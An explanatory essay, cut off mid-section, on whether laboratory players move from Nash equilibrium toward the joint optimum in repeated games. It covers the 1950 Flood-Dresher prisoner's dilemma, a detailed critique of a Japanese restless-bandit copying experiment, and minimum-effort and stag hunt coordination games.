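# Do human players move from Nash equilibrium toward cooperative Pareto outcomes over repeated rounds of a laboratory game?

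## What it means for play to move from Nash to Pareto

Game theory studies situations in which each person's result depends on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In many games, the equilibrium leaves every player worse off than some other outcome they could reach together. Since 1950, experimenters have paid people to play such games repeatedly to see whether they move from the equilibrium to the better outcome, and the results conflict. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) wrote that after more than half a century of experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known of these games, it was still difficult to say whether people learn to cooperate or to defect.

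The word "Pareto" causes some of the confusion, as this example shows. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without talking. The table lists their earnings in dollars, with the row player's first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Row defects** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns $5 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. If Column defects, Row earns $1 by cooperating and $3 by defecting. Row therefore earns $2 more by defecting, whatever Column does. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn $3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, even though each would earn $5 if both cooperated.

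An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change can make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because switching to mutual cooperation would raise both players' earnings. The other three outcomes are, including the two lopsided ones, since any move away from those takes something from the player who has 7. The same is true of every standard two-player prisoner's dilemma (*Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). By this definition, a pair in which one player exploits the other in every round has moved from Nash to Pareto. Hardly any experimenters mean to include that case. They usually mean a move to the joint optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff. In this game that is mutual cooperation, with a total of 10, compared with 8 for each lopsided outcome and 6 for mutual defection.

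Even this depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 10 instead of 7, a defector and a cooperator would together earn 11, and the pair would do best by taking turns defecting. Experimenters often exclude this possibility by requiring that two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a cooperator, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note in their survey of the field, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

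### Where the joint optimum stands to the equilibrium

This game becomes a different problem if the experimenter adds up the two players' earnings and gives each of them half. Mutual cooperation still pays 5 each, but a lopsided outcome now pays 4 each and mutual defection pays 3 each. Cooperating now adds a dollar to a player's own pay whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. This is a common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same share of the group's total, so their interests coincide. The joint optimum of such a game is always an equilibrium, because a player could gain by deviating only if the group's total rose, and the total is already at its maximum. There may also be worse equilibria, which players can improve on only if at least two of them change their choices at once. Players who reach the joint optimum have worked out which choices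 pay the most, without having to resist any temptation to defect.

If players are again paid individually and only the reward for defecting on a cooperator changes, from 7 to 4, a player earns more by cooperating when the partner cooperates (5 rather than 4) but still earns more by defecting when the partner defects (3 rather than 1). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria. This makes the game a coordination game, in which players must settle on the same one of several equilibria. Theorists call this form the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The joint optimum is an equilibrium here too, but aiming for it is risky. If the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, defection earns 3.50 on average and cooperation 3, so theorists call defection risk-dominant.

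The original game, with the 7 restored, is a social dilemma. All players do better if all cooperate, but each gains by not cooperating, so the joint optimum is not an equilibrium of the single round. The usual version for larger groups is the public goods game. Each member decides how much money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally. With four members and a doubled pot, each dollar put in yields two dollars for the group but only fifty cents for the contributor.

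The social dilemma is the only one of these games in which players must give up money in the current round to cooperate. Even a large move toward the joint optimum in a common-payoff or coordination game is therefore not evidence that people resist the temptation to take that money.

### Rounds, partners and endings

A round is one play of the basic game, and a repeated game is a series of rounds with the same partner or group. Subjects often play many repeated games in one sitting. In a 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, which Nannicini (2017) explains for students in *Tales from the Lab*, each subject played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new randomly drawn partner for each. "Over time" can therefore refer to rounds or to repeated games, and cooperation may fall from round to round within each repeated game but still rise from one repeated game to the next.

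Partners matter because a player who will meet the same person again can reward or punish what that person did. Rotating partners after every round removes most of this ability. How the game ends matters just as much. Some experimenters announce the last round in advance. In a 1986 study that appears in EconPort's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had subjects play 25 repeated games of exactly ten rounds each. Others use a method that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978, in which a random draw after each round decides whether another follows. Players are told the probability of continuing, written δ. At δ = 3/4, a repeated game lasts four rounds on average, and the expected number of rounds still to come stays the same however many have been played.

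When players know which round is last, backward induction implies that they should defect in every round. In a ten-round game, nothing follows round ten, so both players should defect in it, as they would in a single play. Nothing done in round nine can then change round ten, so both should defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, and stays certain even after a long run of cooperation that a rational partner should never have begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses a considerable literature on how unrealistic this assumption is.

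If the game ends at random, players have no known last round for the argument to start from. The folk theorem applies instead. If players give enough weight to future payoffs, a repeated game has many equilibria, ranging from no cooperation to cooperation in every round.

With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if both players use Grim, the strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. A player who keeps cooperating earns 5 in each round, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns 7 in that round and 3 in each later round, for an expected total of 7 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 3/4, cooperating earns an expected 20 dollars and defecting earns 16, so neither player gains by defecting. But it is still also an equilibrium for both players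 to use Always Defect, the strategy that never cooperates, because a player who cooperated alone would earn 1 instead of 3.

A rise in cooperation can be a move from a poor Nash equilibrium to a better one, in which case the repeated dilemma resembles a coordination game. When experimenters say that play leaves the Nash equilibrium, they usually mean the equilibrium of the single round. Dal Bó and Fréchette treat the existence of many equilibria as a main reason to run experiments, because both cooperation and defection are consistent with theory and only data can show which one people choose. That choice depends heavily on how confident in their partner players must be before Grim earns them more than always defecting, a threshold called the basin of Always Defect.

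### How experimenters measure the movement

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of all choices that are cooperative. This rate is hard to interpret when games end at random, because one repeated game may last a single round and another twenty, and because choices in later rounds are partly responses to earlier ones. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore concentrate on first-round cooperation, which can be measured in every repeated game and is not affected by earlier moves by the same partner. They concede that this measure is somewhat incomplete, since it does not distinguish a pair that cooperates throughout from one that stops cooperating in round three.

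In games where players pick a number, such as an amount to contribute or a quantity to produce, researchers can measure how far each choice is from the Nash equilibrium and from the joint optimum. They need both distances because a player can move away from Nash and overshoot the optimum. For example, if the equilibrium choice is 12 and the joint optimum is 6, a player who chooses 10 is 2 away from Nash and 4 away from the optimum. A player who chooses 2 is 10 away from Nash but has overshot the optimum and is also 4 away from it.

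Efficiency measures the same movement in money:

efficiency = (payoff − Nash payoff) / (joint-optimum payoff − Nash payoff)

Efficiency is 0 when players earn what the single-round equilibrium would pay them and 1 at the joint optimum, and it can go below 0. Suppose a pair plays the 7-5-3-1 game for ten rounds. Both cooperate in five rounds, exactly one cooperates in two, and both defect in three. Together they earn 50 + 16 + 18 = 84 dollars, or 4.20 per player per round, so their efficiency is (4.20 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 0.6. Some papers use a different measure that is easy to confuse with this one, dividing earnings by the joint-optimum payoff. On that measure, two people who defect in every round of this game would also score 0.6.

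The pair's cooperation rate is also 60 per cent, but the two measures match only because a round in which only one player cooperates totals 8, halfway between 6 and 10. With other payoffs the measures can differ, as they did in the experiment that began this line of research.

### The hundred-round game at RAND

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know whether people would learn to play a Nash equilibrium that paid them badly. They persuaded two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian of UCLA and the mathematician John Williams of RAND, to play one game a hundred times in a row. The two men learned each other's choices but could not otherwise communicate. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs, which were in pennies and are listed with Alchian's first.

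| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid Williams twice as much as Alchian. Over a hundred rounds, equilibrium play would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while full cooperation would have earned Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65 cents.

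Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, a cooperation rate of 73 per cent. These totals and the players' earnings imply that both men cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Williams alone cooperated in 18 and Alchian alone in 8. The pair earned 105 cents, compared with 50 for equilibrium play and 150 for full cooperation, so efficiency was only 55 per cent. Most of the shortfall from full cooperation came from the 18 rounds in which Alchian defected while Williams cooperated. Their combined earnings in those rounds were zero, less than if both had defected. Alchian captured 80 per cent of what full cooperation would have added to his equilibrium earnings, and Williams 30 per cent.

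Both players logged comments as they played, and these help explain the pattern. Williams saw early on that cooperating was worthwhile. Alchian expected defection at first and came round to cooperating after about ten rounds, but he still defected now and then. The blog post *fairness vs goodness* infers from his remarks that he wanted to even up the totals. "He won't share," Alchian complained. Williams, who thought Alchian was crazy, defected in response. They cooperated continuously from round 83 to round 98, then Alchian defected in round 99 and both men did in round 100. Play did move toward the joint optimum, though only late and after much quarrelling. But this was one pair of players, which counts statistically as one observation.

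Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people tend to choose Nash strategies. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the usual theory. Nash, who had seen a draft, disagreed. He wrote to them that the experiment "really amounts to having the players play one large multimove game", and that a strategy for that game must include reactions to what the other player has done. He granted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium over a hundred rounds. But he also described the pair of strategies that theorists now call Grim, which is very nearly an equilibrium in a game of that length and an exact one when the stopping point is uncertain. He thought nobody could reason backward through a hundred rounds, so one should expect cooperation with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".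 He was surprised by how much money the two players had failed to win.

If Nash was right, Alchian and Williams were moving toward a better near-equilibrium of a larger game, and their play did not refute equilibrium theory. He suggested testing this by rotating the players and telling them nothing about the others' choices until all the trials were over. He predicted that the results would be quite different. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation. In 1954 Nash and three co-authors, reporting on their own experiments, advised against keeping the same players together repeatedly, because people tend to treat a run of plays as a single play of a more complicated game.

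## An experiment with 33 students who could talk between rounds

In 2017 a team of Japanese mathematicians and physicists had students who already knew each other play in fixed groups of three for ninety minutes, with two breaks to discuss how to earn more. This was nearly the reverse of what Nash wanted, which was for experimenters to rotate the players and hide their choices from one another until the end. *Optimal Learning Dynamics of Multi Agents in Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Nakamura and colleagues, 2020) reported that the typical student began at the Nash equilibrium and was close to the joint optimum after the first break. But the distance between the two was small, there were few groups, and the way the team paid the students may have completely removed the conflict between the two outcomes.

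### A slot machine whose good arm moves

The game is a restless multiarmed bandit, a kind of slot machine. This one has a single good arm and an unlimited number of bad ones. "Restless" means that the good arm changes at random. In the model, each turn goes to one of three players, chosen at random, and proceeds as follows.

1. A player who knows the good arm pulls it and earns a payoff of 1.
2. A player who does not know it either searches at random or copies. Searching finds the arm with probability q_I = 0.1. Copying finds it with probability q_O = 0.8 if someone else knows it, and always fails if nobody does.
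3. The good arm then moves with probability q_C/N, where q_C = 0.2 and N = 3 is the number of players. That is one chance in fifteen. When the arm moves, everyone who knew it loses it at the same moment.

The good arm therefore stays the same for fifteen turns on average, or about five turns per player. A player's strategy is a single number, the copying rate r, which is the probability of copying rather than searching when the player does not know the good arm.

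In an earlier paper, Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, worked out what a player earns per turn in the long run. The answer depends on the player's own rate r and on the average rate of the other players, r̄:

w(r, r̄) = [q_I + (q_O − q_I)r − q_O·r·P₀] / [a + q_I + (q_O − q_I)r]

P₀ = a/(a + κ), with κ = q_I(1 − r) + (N − 1)q_I(1 − r̄) and a = q_C/(1 − q_C/N)

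Here κ measures how much searching the whole group does, and P₀ is the share of the time in which nobody knows the good arm. The first two terms of the numerator give a player's chance of getting the arm in one attempt if somebody always had it. The third term subtracts the attempts at copying that fail because there is nobody to copy. With the numbers used in the experiment, a is 0.214 and the formula becomes

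w(r, r̄) = [0.1 + 0.7r − 0.8r·P₀] / [0.314 + 0.7r]

If all three players copy at a rate of 0.23, for example, κ is 0.231 and 48 per cent of the time nobody knows the good arm. Each player then earns 0.363, which means each knows the good arm on about 36 per cent of their turns.

### Why too much copying is free riding

Copying does not reduce the payoff of the player who found the arm, because the arm pays the full amount to everyone who knows it. Copying harms the other players because the copier does not search. A successful search helps the searcher and gives the other two players something to copy, while a successful copy helps only the copier. The effect is easiest to see if each player either always searches or always copies. The formula then gives these payoffs.

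| Players who only copy | Each copier earns | Each searcher earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| One | 0.381 | 0.318 | 0.339 |
| Two | 0.251 | 0.318 | 0.273 |
| Three | 0 | – | 0 |

When one player copies and two search, the copier does better than either searcher, and the group does better too. If two copy, both do worse than the remaining searcher. If all three copy, nobody finds the arm again after it moves. Biologists call a version of this Rogers' paradox, after the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Copying has an advantage over learning for oneself while it is rare, but loses that advantage as it spreads.

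Players who can mix the two methods earn more than in any row of this table. The group's total is highest when all three copy at a rate of 0.23, where each earns 0.363. But if each player keeps their own winnings, this is not a Nash equilibrium, and the game is a social dilemma. With two partners at 0.23, a player earns the most by copying at about 0.42, which raises that player's payoff to 0.370 and lowers each partner's to 0.355. If all three keep adjusting in this way, they arrive at the Nash rate of 0.34, where each earns 0.356.

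People do free ride in games of this kind. In *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas*, Toyokawa, Kim and Kameda (2014) had 28 groups of five people choose among thirty slot machines a hundred times. Each person earned their own payoffs and could see how many group members had chosen each machine in the previous round. As play went on, many people came to explore either most of the time or hardly at all. Within a group, those who explored more earned less. The groups still outscored people who played alone, by 397 points to 322, so a group can gain from copying overall even when some members free ride.

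Nakayama and colleagues also studied two rules that could lead players to settle at one rate or the other. Under the first, each player keeps moving toward the rate that would maximise their own payoff, given what the others are doing. The researchers proved that a group following this rule converges on the Nash rate from any starting point. Under the second, which they constructed, each player takes into account how their partners' copying, as well as their own, affects payoffs. They proved that groups following this rule converge on the joint optimum. The experiment was meant to find out which rate people reach.

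### Three half-hours of play

The 33 students came from Kitasato University and Hirosaki University and took part in June and November 2017. Their average age was 20, and all but one were men. They played in eleven groups of three acquaintances, using a web browser. They sat far apart and were not allowed to talk during play. Each group played three thirty-minute rounds, with ten-minute breaks in between when the students could talk about anything. Each student took roughly 300 actions per round, so a "round" here is a long series of plays.

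A student who did not know the good arm could press "Search!" or copy by pressing "Cheat!". A student who knew it could also press "Get Coin!". To make the game more interesting, the experimenters had each find pay one, two or three coins per pull, with equal probability. A coin was worth 3 yen, and each student earned between 2,000 and 3,000 yen in all.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
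| Actions per student | 263 | 319 | 322 |
| Median copying rate | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Mean copying rate | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Estimated copying rate | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.28 to 0.41 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Average payoff | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

A Bayesian model estimated the rates, treating each student's copying rate as the sum of an overall level, a shift for the round, a shift for the group and individual variation. A 95 per cent credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model is right. In the first round, the interval includes the Nash rate of 0.34 and excludes the optimum of 0.23. In the second and third rounds, it includes the optimum and excludes the Nash rate. Nakayama and colleagues concluded that the students became more collaborative over the rounds.

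The medians and the estimates do support a fall in copying by the typical student, but all of it came between the first and second rounds. The median and the estimate both rose slightly after the second break, so the evidence supports a single drop rather than a continuing trend.

The means, however, are 0.31 and 0.30 in the two later rounds, nearer to the Nash rate than to the optimum. They are well above the medians because a minority of students copied a great deal. The Bayesian model gives these students little weight because it assumes that extreme individual rates are fairly common (it uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), so its estimates follow the medians.

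The median is an awkward choice for a study of free riding, since the heavy copiers are the free riders. In an invented group of three, members copy at rates of 0.05, 0.23 and 0.65. The median is 0.23 and the mean is 0.31, the same as for the whole sample in round two. Under the payoff formula, the three would earn 0.328, 0.352 and 0.378, with the heaviest copier earning the most. Their average earnings would be 0.353, slightly less than at the Nash equilibrium. A group's median can therefore be at the joint optimum even when its members are, on average, no better off than at Nash.

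The published standard deviations and standard errors are also inconsistent with each other. A standard error should equal the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. For the copying rate in round two, the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.05, but the standard error should be 0.014 with 33 students or 0.024 with 11 groups. For round three it gives 0.06 and 0.04, but the standard error should be 0.010 or 0.018. Only the first round's figures, 0.07 and 0.02, fit the formula, with the 11 groups as the observations.

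The standard deviations are the more likely culprits. The mean and the median of any set of numbers can differ by at most one standard deviation, and in round two they differ by 0.08, which is exactly the printed value. That could happen only if half the students copied at one rate and half at another, or through lucky rounding. The figures make much more sense if the column actually contains variances, which are squared standard deviations. The standard deviations for rounds two and three would then be about 0.28 and 0.24, and for 33 students these give standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04, as printed. (The first round's standard error would have to be 0.05, so that one would be a misprint.)

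If this is right, students differed from one another by far more than the 0.11 gap between the Nash rate and the optimum. The means in rounds two and three would also be within two standard errors of both benchmarks, and so consistent with either one.

### Payoffs above the model's maximum

If the students had moved to the joint optimum, they should have earned more. Their average payoff rose from 0.40 to 0.42 in round two, but fell to 0.37 in round three. This drop is weak evidence against the claimed movement, because the model predicts a gain of only 2 per cent, from 0.356 at Nash to 0.363 at the optimum. That difference of 0.007 is smaller than the reported standard error of each average payoff, 0.01. It amounts to about four coins, or 13 yen, per student in half an hour, which students could hardly have noticed by trial and error.

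The payoff levels are more of a problem. No combination of fixed copying rates can give a group an average above 0.363, yet the students averaged 0.40 and 0.42 in the first two rounds. On the efficiency scale, where 0 is the Nash payoff and 1 is the joint optimum, the three rounds score about 6, 9 and 2, so the formula evidently does not describe the game the students played.

One likely reason is that people can vary how often they copy. When the good arm moves, everyone who knew it loses it at once. A student whose arm has just stopped giving rewards can infer that there is probably nobody to copy yet, so it is better to search first and try copying a little later. Under the model's rules, a group that always searched when nobody knew the good arm and always copied when somebody did would earn 0.50. The students could not be sure whether anyone knew it, because they were not allowed to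 talk during play, but partial success would put them between 0.363 and 0.50.

Some of the fall in copying after round one could be due to students learning better timing rather than to cooperation. In the perfectly timed group, only about 16 per cent of the attempts to find the arm would be copies. A student who learned not to press "Cheat!" straight after a loss would copy less often and earn more, so even a selfish player would want to learn this.

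The varying number of coins adds another complication. A student who had found an arm that paid only one coin could press "Search!" or "Cheat!" again to try for a better one, and copying was the better choice because it was far more likely to succeed. The model does not include this option. Nakayama and colleagues do not say whether these extra presses count toward a student's copying rate. If they do, the rates in the table mix free riding with attempts to improve a poor find, and the benchmarks of 0.34 and 0.23 apply to only part of what the students did.

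It is also unclear whether the long-run formula suits half-hour rounds in which people change their behaviour as they go. Nakayama and colleagues warned in 2017 that assuming a steady state might be unrealistic in a laboratory, and they repeated in 2020 that a time-dependent theory might explain experiments better.

### How the students divided the money

The greatest uncertainty is how the three group members divided their total reward, which Nakayama and colleagues do not report. They write that the total was "in proportion to the total number of coins acquired by them", and that this gave group members an incentive to cooperate.

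If they divided it equally, the game the students were actually paid for was a common-payoff game, in which the joint optimum was an equilibrium and the rate of 0.34 was not. Suppose all three copy at 0.34 and one cuts back to about 0.15. That player finds the arm less often, but the partners find it more often, and each player's equal share rises from 0.356 to 0.360, so a completely selfish player would make this change. On this reading, the students began with a poor strategy and moved toward the one that paid each of them best.

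Each student may instead have received 3 yen for each of their own coins, which would also make the group's reward proportional to its total. In that case the game was a social dilemma, and a move from 0.34 to 0.23 would be a move away from equilibrium toward cooperation. The range of earnings is consistent with both arrangements, since both would give the average student the same amount. But equal division seems more likely, because Nakayama and colleagues describe the study as a cooperative type of experiment and list a noncooperative one, to test whether people adopt the Nash strategy, as future work.

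Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024) directly compared the two ways of paying people in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*. They had 160 people in Berlin look for buried coins in a virtual castle courtyard, playing in 40 anonymous groups of four for four rounds of twelve minutes. A player could search alone or run over to a patch that someone else was already digging. In half the groups, each player's pay depended on their own coins, and in the other half it depended on the group's average.

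The difference appeared when the coins lay in a few rich patches, which are hard to find. Joining someone else's patch then helped the individual, but groups did better when fewer players dug in the same place. Players paid for their own coins were more likely to stop searching and head for a successful player. They also collected about 8 fewer coins per round than when the same number of coins lay in many small patches. Players paid by the group average did equally well in both environments.

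Players joined a patch they had seen someone digging 6 percentage points more often under individual pay than under group pay, but the evidence for a difference was weak, with an interval from 3 points lower to 16 points higher. Deffner and colleagues found a clearer effect when they used a statistical model to infer, from each player's movements, when that player had decided to approach someone. An important difference from the Japanese game is that a patch runs out, so a player who joins it takes coins that the finder would have had. Still, the study compared groups that differed only in how the experimenters paid them, which the student experiment did not do, and it found that group pay made people rely less on the discoveries of others.

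Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) found a similar result with a simpler task in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*. They asked people to estimate quantities, with or without information about other people's answers. People rewarded individually shifted toward others' answers when they could see them, while those rewarded collectively did not, and the collectively rewarded groups' joint estimates stayed more accurate. So it is quite plausible that sharing the money was enough to reduce copying among the Japanese students.

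Pay did not change between the first round and the second, so it cannot by itself explain why copying fell at that point, but it may explain why copying fell rather than rose. In the Berlin experiment, too, the benefit of group pay took time to appear. Players in the rich-patch environment earned about the same under either scheme in their first round. In their second consecutive round there, those on group pay collected 15 coins more than those on individual pay. People who share their earnings seem to need some practice to learn how to use the arrangement.

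### Talk, practice and the "Cheat!" button

Every group had the same two breaks to talk, and there was no silent group for comparison. By the second round, the students had talked for ten minutes and played for half an hour, so either could explain a change in how they played. Talking helps people cooperate in many social dilemmas, and it may well have done so here. But students could also have used the breaks to compare notes on when copying works, which would help even players with no conflict of interest.

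Students got faster with practice, averaging 263 actions in the first half-hour and 319 in the second, an increase of 21 per cent. Because faster play meant more coins, this affected earnings far more than moving from the Nash rate to the optimum, which would have added 2 per cent. If the average payoff is roughly the share of actions that earned something, a student had about 105 actions that earned coins in the first round, 134 in the second and 119 in the third. A student who looked only at the number of coins would have seen a large improvement after the first break, whatever had happened to the copying rate.

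An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers cannot fill this gap. In *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect*, Yoshida, Hisakado and Mori (2015) had 67 students play a related game and paid each individually for finishing among the top 20 of 121 players. The other 120 players were computer programs whose moves the researchers had recorded beforehand, so the student could copy them but not be copied. Searching therefore could not help anyone else, and copying could not harm them, so the game had no joint optimum for the students to reach.

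The name of the copying button may also have mattered. "Cheat!" is an odd label for a move that a group needs in moderation, and a student who knew the other two might have been reluctant to press it or to admit to it in the break. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) tested a similar label. Subjects played 20 single-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different partner whose choices a computer determined. Some subjects chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and others between "A" and "B".

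In the first experiment, with 98 subjects, the labels made no difference to cooperation. In the second, with 93, partners took money from subjects who had defected against them, and the moral labels increased cooperation. Mieth and colleagues suggest that a moral label affects cooperation when people also experience punishment for breaking the norm. The Japanese students could not fine one another, but they could complain in person after half an hour. Applying this explanation to them is speculative because all eleven groups saw the same button. If the label had an effect, it could have lowered copying equally throughout, or more strongly after the students had talked.

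To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need at least four kinds of group, combining breaks for discussion or no breaks with players keeping their own coins or sharing them equally. A fall in copying among the silent groups would suggest that practice reduces copying. If players kept their own coins and copying fell further in the groups that talked, that would be evidence that talk moves people from Nash equilibrium toward the joint optimum against their immediate interest.

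### How much eleven groups can show

The 33 students formed eleven independent groups of three. Members of a group copied from one another and discussed their strategy together. If one student convinced the other two to search more, all three copying rates would fall for a single reason. The experiment therefore provides only eleven observations on whether groups change over time. Toyokawa and colleagues likewise used each group's average score as one data point when they compared the performance of groups that had received different kinds of information.

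The simplest test for eleven groups is a sign test, which counts how many of them reduced their copying. By chance alone, each group would be equally likely to go up or down. The probability of at least nine groups moving in the same direction would then be 6.5 per cent, which is above the usual limit of 5 per cent. For ten or more it would be 1.2 per cent, so a significant result needs at least ten groups to move the same way. Nakayama and colleagues do not report how many did.

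A paired test is more sensitive because it also uses the size of each group's change. With eleven groups, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect only if the average change is at least 0.94 times the standard deviation of the changes, which is a large effect by the usual conventions of psychology. Detecting a medium effect, half a standard deviation, with the same probability would take 34 groups.

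The paper does not report how much groups vary, so the change in the copying rate that this represents can only be estimated roughly. The corrected figures suggest a standard deviation between students of about 0.27. If the members of a group were no more alike than strangers, group averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. If a group's averages in consecutive rounds also had a correlation of 0.5, the changes between rounds would have the same standard deviation. The test could then reliably detect only a shift of about 0.15 or more, which is larger than the distance from the Nash rate to the joint optimum.

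The Bayesian analysis finds a clear change partly because it uses the data more fully and partly because of its assumptions. It allows each group its own level of copying, but does not allow a group to change in its own way between rounds. If three friends agree in a discussion to search more, the analysis counts their three lower copying rates as separate pieces of evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The model also does not account for the same students playing in all three rounds. This probably makes the result look less certain, since comparing each student with their own earlier behaviour would remove some of the individual variation. The published summary does not show which error is larger.

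The probable fall in the typical student's copying rate is still worth explaining, and an experiment to explain it would not be hard to run. In 2017, Nakayama and colleagues proposed first having one person play against programs that copy at exactly the Nash rate, to see whether the person would do the same. They planned to test groups of people next. In 2020 they again listed individually rewarded play as a subject for future work. No follow-up with either a single person or a group appears to have been published.

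## When the efficient outcome is already an equilibrium

If the Japanese students shared their coins equally, any one of them could have moved the group closer to the joint optimum by copying less. A coordination game is harder because a player who abandons a bad equilibrium alone loses money, so a group can stay at an outcome that every member dislikes. In the game experimenters have used most to study this, large groups have nearly always ended up at the worst equilibrium.

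### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had undergraduates at Texas A&M University choose whole numbers from 1 to 7. The number stands for effort on a joint task that goes only as well as its least diligent member allows. Each player's earnings in a round, in dollars, were:

payoff = 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number) + 0.60

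If everyone chooses 7, each earns 1.40 − 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30 dollars. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 dollars. Every outcome in which all players choose the same number is a Nash equilibrium. When all choose 7, a player who drops to 6 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents because the minimum falls. When all choose 1, a player who alone goes up to 7 doesn't change the minimum and earns 10 cents instead of 70.

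The groups had 14 to 16 members, who could not talk to each other and usually learned only the lowest number chosen after each round. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that the players' first choices varied widely, then fell quickly, and that within ten rounds 72 per cent of the players were choosing 1. In all seven groups the minimum was 1 in every round after the third. From then on, anyone who chose a higher number earned less than the worst equilibrium pays.

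The players understood the game. In a second series of rounds, the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never pay less than choosing a lower number. In the first of these rounds 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 per cent did. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84 per cent were choosing 1. Crawford attributes the difference to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the other players will do. In some sessions the experimenters revealed everyone's choices after each round, but this seems to have made little difference.

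### Risk dominance

A two-player stag hunt is the easiest game in which to measure how much a player can doubt that the other will choose stag before hare becomes the better choice. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) used games like this one, in which the entries in the payoff table are the player's own points.

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
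|---|---|---|
| **Play stag** | 90 | 20 |
| **Play hare** | 65 | 60 |

If the partner is equally likely to play stag or hare, stag earns 55 points on average and hare earns 62.5, so hare is risk-dominant. Stag is the better choice only if the partner plays it with a probability above 40/65, or about 62 per cent. Theorists call the remaining 38 per cent, the highest chance of the partner playing hare at which stag is still worth playing, the basin of attraction of stag. A larger basin makes the efficient choice safer. If a lone stag player earned 30 instead of 20 and a lone hare player 45 instead of 65, the basin would be 60 per cent and stag would be risk-dominant.

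In the main experiment, each subject played sixteen such games at once for fifteen rounds, with a new partner every round. Averaged over all the games, the share choosing stag fell from 61 to 51 per cent, but it rose in some games and fell in others. In the game with the smallest basin, 9 per cent, stag fell from 40 per cent of choices in the first round to 9 per cent in the last. In the game with the largest, 76 per cent, it rose from 84 to 97 per cent. Practice therefore made play more or less efficient depending on how much players lost from a mismatch.

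Risk dominance alone is a poor predictor of whether a particular group will settle on stag or hare. In one game where stag was narrowly risk-dominant, the share of subjects playing stag rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. Dal Bó and colleagues also reanalysed eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects. Where hare was risk-dominant, the share playing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 per cent in some sessions to 100 per cent in others.

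Behaviour also depended on whether subjects played other games at the same time. In the game shown in the table, choices of stag fell from 47 to 20 per cent when subjects played it alongside fifteen other games. When other subjects played only that game, stag became more common with practice and reached a high level. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that sixteen simultaneous games were too much to think about, but subjects who played a single, more complicated game with five choices behaved much like those who had two choices.

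### Why large groups do worse

The same arithmetic explains most of the effect of group size in the minimum-effort game. Suppose a player expects everyone else to choose either 1 or 7 and is deciding between the same two numbers. Choosing 1 earns 70 cents for certain. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others choose 7, and 10 cents if any of them chooses 1. The player should choose 7 only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that all the others will. That requires being 50 per cent confident in a single partner, but about 95 per cent confident in each of fifteen others who choose independently.

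*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected the fifth-round results of several experiments with versions of this game. The last column adds the confidence a player needs under the payoffs above.

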